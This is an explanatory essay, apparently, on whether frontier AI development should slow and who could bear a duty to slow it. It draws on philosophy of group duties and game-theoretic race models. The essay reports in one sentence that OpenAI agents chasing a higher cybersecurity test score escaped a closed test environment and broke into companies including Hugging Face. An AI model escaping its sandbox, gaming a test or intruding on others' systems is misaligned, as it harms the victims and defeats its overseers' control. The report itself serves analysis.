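# Collective duties to slow AI when no single company or state can halt it

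## A slowdown that nobody can bring about alone

Employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the speed of AI development, on 28 July 2026. Most signatories work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, which are frontier developers, companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The signatories ask the United States government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" that the world could use to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build further AI systems.

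They ask for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now, because society, they write, "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. They don't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would order one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Beatrice Nolan that they "don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

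The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced a tally from the first evening. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, it put the share of employees who had signed at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI division. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

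The signatories turned to a government because of competition. They write that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, and that the world has no tools for slowing the whole field. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented alongside his signature that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, so "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

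The call came in 2026 because AI had begun to do much of the work of AI research, and because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had begun to break into other companies' computers. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

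By September Amodei had gone further than the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, and that this could not wait. His sentence and Gao's both have "we" as their subject, and it is not obvious whom the word refers to. Anthropic can slow its own work, but nobody controls the whole field.

### Duties and the groups that might have them

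A duty is something that an agent, called the duty bearer, must do and does wrong to leave undone without an excuse. If a child falls into a pool while a lifeguard is on watch, the lifeguard has a duty to pull the child out. By contrast, someone who says during a drought that it ought to rain means only that rain would be welcome, and nobody does wrong if it stays dry.

A group can have duties, just as a person can. A company, for example, can owe a debt, and it still owes the debt after everyone who signed for the loan has left. It can owe the debt because its board and managers give it a procedure for turning many people's views into one decision and carrying it out. A group with such a procedure is a group agent, and states are group agents too. OpenAI used its procedure in the summer, when it paused parts of its own model development after the Hugging Face breach.

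Neither the frontier developers as a group nor the developers and states together have a board or a way to vote. Both groups are unorganised, like a dozen strangers on a beach who see that a swimmer is trapped under a boat and that lifting it would take six people. If the strangers as a group must lift the boat, they have a collective duty, which is a single duty held by the group itself.

Drivers on a motorway, by contrast, each have a duty to keep to the speed limit, and each can do so whatever the others do. "The drivers must keep to the limit" is shorthand for thousands of separate duties. Much depends on whether "the frontier developers must slow down" is more like the motorway or the beach. Each developer can cut its own speed, as a driver can. But slowing the field, which would give society time, requires enough developers to act together.

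A duty of this kind concerns what an agent must do next, while blame concerns what it has already done. Jacob Coxon was assigning blame when he left Anthropic in September and wrote that neither his employer nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei, writing about the Hugging Face breach, said that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to them, which puts a duty on companies that had no part in it. An agent can have either the duty or the blame without the other. A stranger on the beach who had nothing to do with the accident may still have to help lift the boat, and the person who caused the accident may be too weak to help.

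### Six claims that cannot all be true

With these terms the difficulty takes the form of six claims, each of which looks reasonable when read alone:

1. Frontier AI development ought to slow down across the whole field.
2. A duty needs a bearer: if this ought to happen, someone must have the duty to bring it about.
3. Only agents can bear duties.
4. The frontier developers and the states together are not an agent.
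5. No single agent can slow the whole field.
6. Agents have duties only to do what they can do.

The first three claims together imply that some agent has a duty to slow the field. The developers and states cannot collectively be that agent, because they do not form one. The same is true of any smaller set without a common procedure for making decisions, such as the American and Chinese governments. So the agent must be a single company, state or person. But no single agent can slow the whole field, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. This leaves no agent who could have the duty, so at least one of the six claims must be rejected or revised.

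The simplest response is to give up claim 2, the demand for a bearer, and treat "development ought to slow" like "it ought to rain". A slower field would then be better, but nobody in particular would have to bring it about. This position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with what people like Gao write, because they mean to tell somebody to do something.

Another answer is to deny claim 3, that only agents can bear duties. The strangers on the beach can lift the boat together, though none can do it alone. If this joint ability is enough for a duty, a group can have one before it organises, and so can the developers and states. But it is hard to explain how a group that cannot make a decision can be bound to act on one.

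Claim 4, that the developers and states are not an agent, may be true now but not in five years. On this view, each of them now has a different and smaller duty that it can fulfil alone, which is to take steps towards forming a body that could slow the field. Philosophers call this a collectivization duty. *Pacing the Frontier* fits the pattern, since its signatories ask one government to help build the means of coordination and leave the slowing for later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would also like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

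The Next Web quoted a reply to the signatories from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This does not refute claim 5, that no single agent can slow the whole field. Anthropic grants that one company could pause immediately, but expects the main effect to be a new front-runner. How strongly competition supports that expectation depends on the payoffs of racing. But Sinofsky is right that a company that cannot slow the field can still slow itself, and the six claims do not settle whether it must.

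That leaves claim 6, the principle that philosophers call "ought implies can". The signatories write of pressure, and Gao writes that no actor is *willing* to stop alone, but neither says that anyone is unable to. A debtor who would rather keep the money still has to pay, and if every developer chose to slow down tomorrow, the field would slow. So someone who accepts the principle can still doubt that it excuses the developers, and has to ask what each party owes if the others keep choosing to race.

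### Whether development should slow at all

The remaining option is to deny claim 1, and many people do. "Slowdown" covers any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development, so people who all call for one can want quite different things. Pacing limits how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. A pause temporarily stops the development of more capable systems. A halt is an open-ended stop across the whole field.

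In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the time to negotiate with China, and resuming slowly if the talks fail. An open letter of October 2025 asked for something closer to a halt (Fortune, 2025). It gave no restart date and called on the leading companies to stop pursuing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support.

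In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates what divides these camps with a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had at first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50, but after reading the second essay, which quantified the proposal, he decided that 85 was fairer. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop the car.

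The case for slowing starts from what the developers say they cannot yet do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that no experiment could confirm, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was small or very large.

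Even if AI is dangerous, slowing it helps only if the extra time can be used to make it safer. Amodei's argument is the most useful here, partly because he used to reject its conclusion. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures that matter. Current models do show them, so researchers can now study them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland agrees that extra time now would improve safety but doubts that two years would be anything like enough.

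Some sceptics reject the danger itself. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) disputes that AI which improves its own software would become autonomous and all-powerful. In June, Anthropic listed a stall in progress among the possible futures, though an unlikely one, and conceded that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Three months later, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. That makes an early stall less plausible, but it does not show that the process ends in a system beyond anyone's control.

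Other opponents accept that there is some danger but object to the harm that delay would do. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay means the deaths of people who could have been saved. This is a much stronger objection to Lifland's slowdown of many years than to a modest limit on speed. Money is also at stake. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on AI.

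Rivals with fewer scruples are also an obstacle. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic made a related point in June, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. This is a strong objection to slowing alone, but it has little force against a slowdown that also bound China, unless no such agreement is possible. To that extent, Bessent's argument supports claim 5, that no single agent can slow the field, more than it challenges claim 1.

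The worry about concentrated power is harder to set aside, because it would apply even if every country took part. A body able to slow every developer in the world would itself be very powerful. A slowdown could also protect the companies already in front, and critics suspect that this is why those companies ask for one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented wide access to advanced AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the statement, wants democratic processes, not the laboratories, to set the pace. That would resolve the complaint about who decides only if such processes could reach across borders, and at present none does. But racing also protects poorly against concentrated power if the winner is whichever company first has AI that can build its own successors.

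The balance of these considerations depends on how likely disaster is and how much a given delay would reduce that likelihood, and informed people disagree widely about both. The puzzle doesn't arise for a reader who concludes that development should not slow. From here on, we assume that claim 1 is true, at least in the mild form of pacing, and ask who would then owe what to whom.

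## How competition keeps each developer racing

When one company slows down, the effect on the field depends on how its rivals respond, and their response depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is the usual tool for analyzing these responses. They matter for ethics because they determine how much one company can achieve alone and what kind of coordination the companies would need. Companies that would cheat on any agreement need a threat of punishment, while those that would keep one as long as the others did need only assurance, meaning good evidence that the others will do their part.

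### Two labs and the cost of a catastrophe

In an invented example, two equal labs each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or slow down. If both choose the same, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. If a catastrophe happens, each lab loses an amount D, no matter which lab caused it. A lab's expected payoff is its earnings minus D times the chance of catastrophe. For example, if D is 100 and both labs slow down, each lab's expected payoff is 50 minus 5, or 45.

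| Cost of a catastrophe to each lab (D) | Each lab, if both slow | Each lab, if both race | The racing lab, if only one races | The slowing lab, if only one races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 30 | 75 | −5 |
| 600 | 20 | −70 | 0 | −80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −150 | −60 | −140 |

When D is 100, a lab does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 75 instead of 45 if the other lab slows, and 30 instead of −5 if the other lab races. So two labs that each judge their own interests correctly will both race and get 30 each, although each would have got 45 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated.

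When D is 600, each lab does best by matching the other. If the other lab slows, a lab gets 20 by slowing and 0 by racing. If the other lab races, it gets −80 by slowing and −70 by racing. Both slowing and both racing are stable, because neither lab gains by changing course alone, but each lab is 90 worse off when both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

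The thresholds between these cases come from comparing the earnings a lab loses by slowing with the value of the lower risk. Slowing always costs a lab 40 in earnings, from 90 to 50 or from 50 to 10. If the other lab slows too, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5%, which is worth a tenth of D and exceeds 40 when D is above 400. If the other lab races, the chance falls only from 20% to 15%, which is worth a twentieth of D and exceeds 40 only when D is above 800. Whatever the other lab does, a lab therefore does better by racing when D is below 400 and by slowing when D is above 800. Between 400 and 800, slowing is the better choice only for a lab that thinks the other is likely enough to slow.

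That middle band exists because, in this example, one lab's restraint adds more safety when the other lab also holds back. If the chance of catastrophe with only one lab racing were 10% instead of 15%, then for D between 400 and 800 each lab would want to slow only if the other raced. Each would keep racing in the hope that the other would slow first. This is a game of chicken, and it makes agreement harder. The kind of race the labs are in therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how much safety each additional lab's restraint adds.

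### Enforcement, assurance and clear thinking

Promises are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab would gain by breaking its word, so somebody has to change the payoffs. With D at 100, a fine of more than 35 on any lab that raced would make slowing the better choice whatever the other lab did. After an open letter in March 2023 asked AI labs for a six-month pause, the philosopher Tim Juvshik compared a company that races while others pause to a passenger who uses the subway without paying. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, he writes that enforceable regulation is often the only alternative where trust and goodwill cannot prevent free riding.

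Juvshik adds that philosophers tend to think free riding is wrong because free riders do not reciprocate when others contribute their share. In the example, a lab that races alone behaves worse than a fare dodger, since it also takes 40 from the lab that slowed. But this criticism does not apply to a race in which nobody has slowed yet, because nobody has contributed.

Labs in an assurance game don't need fines to make them slow if each is confident enough that the other will. With D at 600, slowing is the better bet if a lab thinks the chance that the other will slow is above one in three. The required chance is lower the worse a catastrophe would be. For any D between 400 and 800 it is 800/D − 1, which is 60% when D is 500 and falls towards zero as D approaches 800.

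In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher argues that the actual race is a stag hunt. In the post's model, a race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the chance of losing control of AI rises. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10% chance of doom. Above that, a treaty strictly needs no enforcement, and the hard part is verification and assurance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) make similar arguments about states. A table in the second paper gives each state a payoff of 5 if neither races, while a state that races alone gets only 3. The argument depends on that ordering, and a government that thought catastrophe very unlikely would reverse it and face a prisoner's dilemma.

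When D is above 800, the labs need neither fines nor assurance to slow down. With D at 1,000, a lab that races against a slow rival gets −60, whereas slowing would give it 0. Racing also leaves it worse off if the rival races. A lab that still races has misjudged either the danger or what it stands to lose, and the remedy is better evidence and clearer thinking.

Executives' remarks suggest an assurance game, though not conclusively. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether he would call for a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. He replied, "I think so." According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knew its rivals would pause would still want to race, so Hassabis's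 answer, taken at face value, fits an assurance game. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also has good reason to give that answer, because it would prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone, and the answer doesn't commit it to anything.

### From a single choice to a race over time

Formal models of the AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability level, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

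"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. If capability ranges from 0 to 1, enmity between teams is at its maximum and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to zero. If two teams with maximum enmity know exactly how capable each of them is, the chance rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

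These teams choose only once, so none of them can slow down and see whether the others follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, remove that restriction and ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm sees what the other has done so far and chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

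There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a risk that stays the same or grows the further that firm goes, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing in this model means moving at speed g to stay level with the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises, so without a disaster both firms earn more when they advance together.

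Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem compares the danger of racing with two cutoffs. They express the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the model's actual risk. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is what that extra speed yields when both firms race, and the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is what it yields when only one does.

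- Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. Firms that start level with the threshold cannot sustain permanent joint pacing.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never did.

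In one numerical example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Per unit of starting profit, two firms level with the threshold each get 0.400 if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead cannot get the better result by slowing on its own. Against a rival that always races, it gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and 0.345 if it races at once.

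Below the lower cutoff, the danger is so small beside the profits that each firm does better when both race than when both slow, and neither wants a slowdown. Game theorists call this a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It cannot arise in the invented example, because the two labs earn the same 50 whether both race or both slow. It can arise in the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two unsafe players there earn 2 each per round and two safe players only 1 each, so both do better by playing safe only if the risk that players can build up exceeds about 13%. In a deadlock, a slowdown would benefit only people outside the firms, so no assurance between the firms would bring it about.

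The prisoner's dilemma disappears too. Wherever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, the model has an equilibrium in which they pace, because each firm knows that if it speeds up, its rival will see this and race as well. As long as the hazard stays below a ceiling, Fudenberg and Koh prove the same for a much wider range of profit functions, using a strategy in which each firm paces until anyone departs from the pacing path, then races forever. A rival's response can therefore deter a firm from racing where a government would otherwise have to. But racing can remain an equilibrium alongside pacing, so the firms still have to settle on pacing.

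The threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. AI companies run their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a firm that cheats during that lag builds a lead before anyone can respond. In the middle region, with a cap on the hazard, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because their teams can use it only to adjust their own safety, whereas firms that act over time can also use it to check on one another.

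However, faster news that a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop but never restart, where each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, speeding up the news can at first hurt cooperation, because each firm would rather wait for news that its rival has stopped than stop at an agreed time. A firm is better off stopping first only when the news arrives faster still.

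*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has other limits. Its model includes only two firms, which profit from capability in the same way and know exactly how dangerous each step is. The safety threshold rises by itself, so neither firm can speed it up by spending more on safety. The theorem also doesn't establish which region the real companies are in. When the threshold is far below the frontier, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. This result is discouraging if safety research is as far behind as Hubinger and Pachocki fear.

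### Why labs exceed the pace they would choose together

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the endpoint sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Reaching the endpoint earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and in the main case a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

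Gan takes the racing pace from an AI Futures Project scenario in which three labs at full speed take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three, solely to maximize their joint profit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. So the labs would want to go much more slowly even if they considered only their own interests.

Suppose one of the three labs could take a month longer, which would reduce the cumulative hazard over the whole period. For the three labs together, the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25%, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab choosing for itself bears only a third of the loss that its speed threatens, since the rest falls on its two rivals, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. The delay would also lower its chance of winning the prize, which raises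 the threshold by another 7.5 percentage points. The lab therefore refuses any delay that removes less than about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold the labs would set together.

The joint hurdle is r, and the hurdle for one lab among N is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the prize did not depend on speed, κ would be zero, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%. The share of the gap in risk due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first, and 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the harm its speed could cause.

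More labs make the race worse. In Gan's main case, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them, much as two labs in the invented example can end up with −70 each.

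Open source, in an ideal form, has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance them all together. Both reasons for exceeding the joint pace would vanish, and the labs would voluntarily slow to that pace. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model omits. Helping foreign rivals could undo the benefit, so the result is a poor argument for publishing everything now.

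In the model, labs respond to extra safety work by racing harder, which offsets part of its benefit. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. For the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, does not slow the race. If only one lab adopted the pace that a common rule would set, it would achieve 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

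These figures look more precise than they are, because the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether competition drives the real one. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the hurdle for a racing lab is then about 7 times the joint hurdle instead of 33. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, however strong the contest is.

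Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to stay at the joint pace, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interested firms sometimes can. The results differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch their rivals and respond, while Gan's labs choose a research share only once, so the others cannot respond if one breaks its pledge, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Which model fits better depends on how soon real companies would notice that a rival had sped up and whether they could still catch up.

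### Outsiders, states and conscience

Both models include only the firms' own losses. A company cannot lose more than everything it has, but a catastrophe could kill billions of other people. Suppose that in the invented example D is 100 and the rest of the world also loses 100,000 in a catastrophe. A lab that races then gains 30 or 35 for itself and imposes an expected loss of 5,000 or 10,000 on everyone outside the labs. That loss is far larger than what is at stake between the labs. Outsiders could also benefit from AI, such as through new medicines, and Gan's payoffs omit those benefits too. So the pace that is best for the labs as a group may be too fast or too slow for the world.

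Foreign competitors are missing as well, though other models treat states as the players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are equal and know fairly well what it takes to win, and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give two thresholds like those at 400 and 800. A joint moratorium becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would stop whatever its rival does only if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad.

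Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Players in the race experiment similarly turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In such a race, an agreement has to change the payoffs of the state behind, since the leader already prefers to pause. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor that chooses once, and they acknowledge that elections and domestic rivalries could lead a real government to act against its long-term interest.

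An agreement between states may also weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a companion model in which two countries pause together while their stock of computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, but two years later it would need less than 6. This leaves less time to respond to secret cheating, so the countries need more monitoring to compensate. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold at all. These durations depend on assumed payoffs, but the mechanism applies to any pause that lets computing power keep growing.

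All these models assume that the players care only about their own gains and losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they gave some weight to society's losses. In the invented example, such a lab would in effect have a higher D, and above 800 it would slow whatever its rival did. But if this concern raises one lab's D from 100 to 600 while the other's stays at 100, both still race. The indifferent lab races regardless, so the conscientious lab gets −70 from racing and −80 from slowing. It races too, and can truthfully say that it would have slowed if its rival had.

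However, a lab need not weigh moral reasons against the benefits of racing. Someone may refuse to endanger strangers even when a rival will endanger them almost as much anyway. A lab that refused for that reason would slow down at any value of D.

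## The argument that only organised groups can have duties

A lab that refuses to endanger strangers can slow itself down, but the rest of the field may carry on without it. So the "we" in Amodei's call to slow down seems to mean a group. Environmental writers use "we" the same way about climate change, and the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith thinks many of them are mistaken, because she holds that a group has no duties unless it can decide and act as a group. If she is right, claim 3 of the puzzle, that only agents can bear duties, is true, and "The frontier developers must slow the field" is either false or shorthand for something else.

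Saying that an unorganised group has a duty is sometimes harmless shorthand for saying that each member has one. Lawford-Smith imagines a supermarket that will ban plastic bags only if no customer complains. "The customers should not complain" then means that each customer should not complain. A charity that asks the world for money for mosquito nets is also addressing each donor, because every extra donation buys more nets. But suppose three friends find a stalled car that will move only if all three push, and two of them refuse. The third friend has no duty to push uselessly on her own. At most, she has a duty to push if the others will.

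Slowing AI resembles both the nets and the car. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk a little even if the others race on, so it is somewhat like a donation. If pausing alone mainly puts another company in the lead, as Anthropic expects, it is more like pushing the car alone. Either way, companies can achieve much of the benefit only by acting together, and the dispute is about who has a duty to bring about that part.

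### Why a duty needs something that can decide

The philosopher Stephanie Collins has developed the argument in most detail. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she started from the idea that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group needs enough structure to be one. Her book *Group Duties* (2019) made decisions central. She sets out the main argument in *Precis of Group Duties*, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

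1. Anything that can have duties can make decisions.
2. A group that is not an agent cannot make decisions.
3. So a group that is not an agent cannot have duties.

Collins first defended premise 1 by appealing to moral credit. Whoever fulfils a duty earns credit for it. Earning credit requires acting for the reasons that make the action right, and that requires making a decision. In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, she points out that a trained dog can be reliably gentle and a table can stand where it will hurt nobody. Both meet the standard a duty would set, but neither has a duty. She thinks the best explanation is that neither can make decisions for moral reasons, though she concedes that this kind of inference is never conclusive.

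Collins's critics offered counterexamples to the claim about credit, and in a later paper, *Abilities and Obligations*, she argues instead that the function of a duty is to guide action. People who demand or advise something leave the decision to the addressee, so they presuppose that the addressee can make one. Collins adds that someone with a good excuse for not doing their duty may still owe an apology or some compensation. A creature that cannot make decisions owes nothing of the sort, which suggests that it never had the duty.

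A company's board can hear a demand to slow down, weigh it and instruct the staff. But a letter to "the frontier developers" reaches several boards, and each can decide only for its own company. No shared body weighs the demand on behalf of them all.

On Collins's view, premise 2 would hold even if the developers all made the same decision. If every chief executive resolved that the field should slow, Collins would deny that the field had decided anything, mainly because each would still have the final say over only their own company. If only most of them resolved it, no rule would make the majority's view the group's view. Debate does not change this, because members of an internet forum who talk one another into the same plan still each make up their own mind.

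Conditional promises are a harder case, and Hassabis's answer about a pause comes close to one. If every chief executive promised to pause as long as the others did, their promises together might settle what every company did. The philosopher David Velleman describes two people arranging a walk in this way. One offers to go if the other will, the other accepts, and neither statement settles anything alone. Collins replies that if a driver decides to turn left only if the car ahead does, both drivers' decisions cause the turn, but the drivers have not decided anything together. She thinks the walkers' exchange is likewise a series of causes and not a single decision. Her argument is more convincing for the drivers than for the walkers, who are talking to each other to settle a shared question.

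Collins limits her later argument to large groups that all sides agree are not agents, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon. The frontier developers are so few that their chief executives could all sit around one table. The argument is therefore stronger for humanity than for the developers.

The argument allows that unorganised groups can have abilities. Collins thinks humanity can probably limit global warming, just as a mob without a leader can storm a building. But abilities help to explain how something came about, while duties are meant to guide what someone does. She therefore calls the long debate over whether such groups have abilities a "red herring" in her *Precis*. The developers could meet the condition in claim 6, that agents have duties only to do what they can do, and still have no collective duty, because they are not an agent.

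### Why companies and states pass the test

Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue that an agent needs only something that plays the part of desires, something that plays the part of beliefs, and a procedure that turns these into decisions. The procedure must also differ from how any one member makes up their own mind, as a majority vote does. On this view, a company can make decisions without having a brain. In an AI company, commercial targets can play the part of desires and test results the part of beliefs, and the board can turn these into decisions.

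A moral agent's decision procedure must also be able to take moral reasons into account. Collins and Lawford-Smith think many groups can meet this condition, because people can recognise the moral reasons that apply to others. The people who design a company can therefore build the moral reasons that apply to it into its decision procedure, for example by requiring a review of the danger to outsiders before each large training run. A company or state with this capacity can have duties even if it often ignores moral reasons, just as a selfish person can.

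In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, Collins sets three conditions for a procedure to unite its members into an agent. The members must be committed, at least by default, to following the procedure's results. The procedure's inputs must come from what members do, such as voting or giving evidence, though the group processes these inputs in its own way. Members' actions in carrying out a decision must also count as the group's. Collins gives the example of a biology teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it because the state has put it on the curriculum. The teaching is both the teacher's action and the state's. Similarly, an OpenAI engineer who disagreed with last summer's pause but stopped work was carrying out OpenAI's decision.

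Collins and Lawford-Smith also defend parity, the claim that group agents can have the same kinds of duties to act that individual people have, and that these duties are no weaker. They discuss duties to keep promises, avoid causing harm, help those in need, repair past wrongs, give up the benefits of injustice and favour those one is close to. One objection is that people create groups for particular purposes. Peter Singer, for instance, thinks that an art gallery would betray its donors if it spent their money on the global poor. An AI company might similarly say that it exists to build AI and reward its investors.

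This objection has some force against a duty to help, but very little against a duty not to harm. Collins and Lawford-Smith point out that the usual justifications for the duty not to harm concern the people at risk, not whoever endangers them. A delivery firm's purpose does not entitle its drivers to speed through a village. If parity holds, a frontier developer cannot escape a duty not to endanger strangers by citing its charter.

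### Collectives, coalitions and combinations

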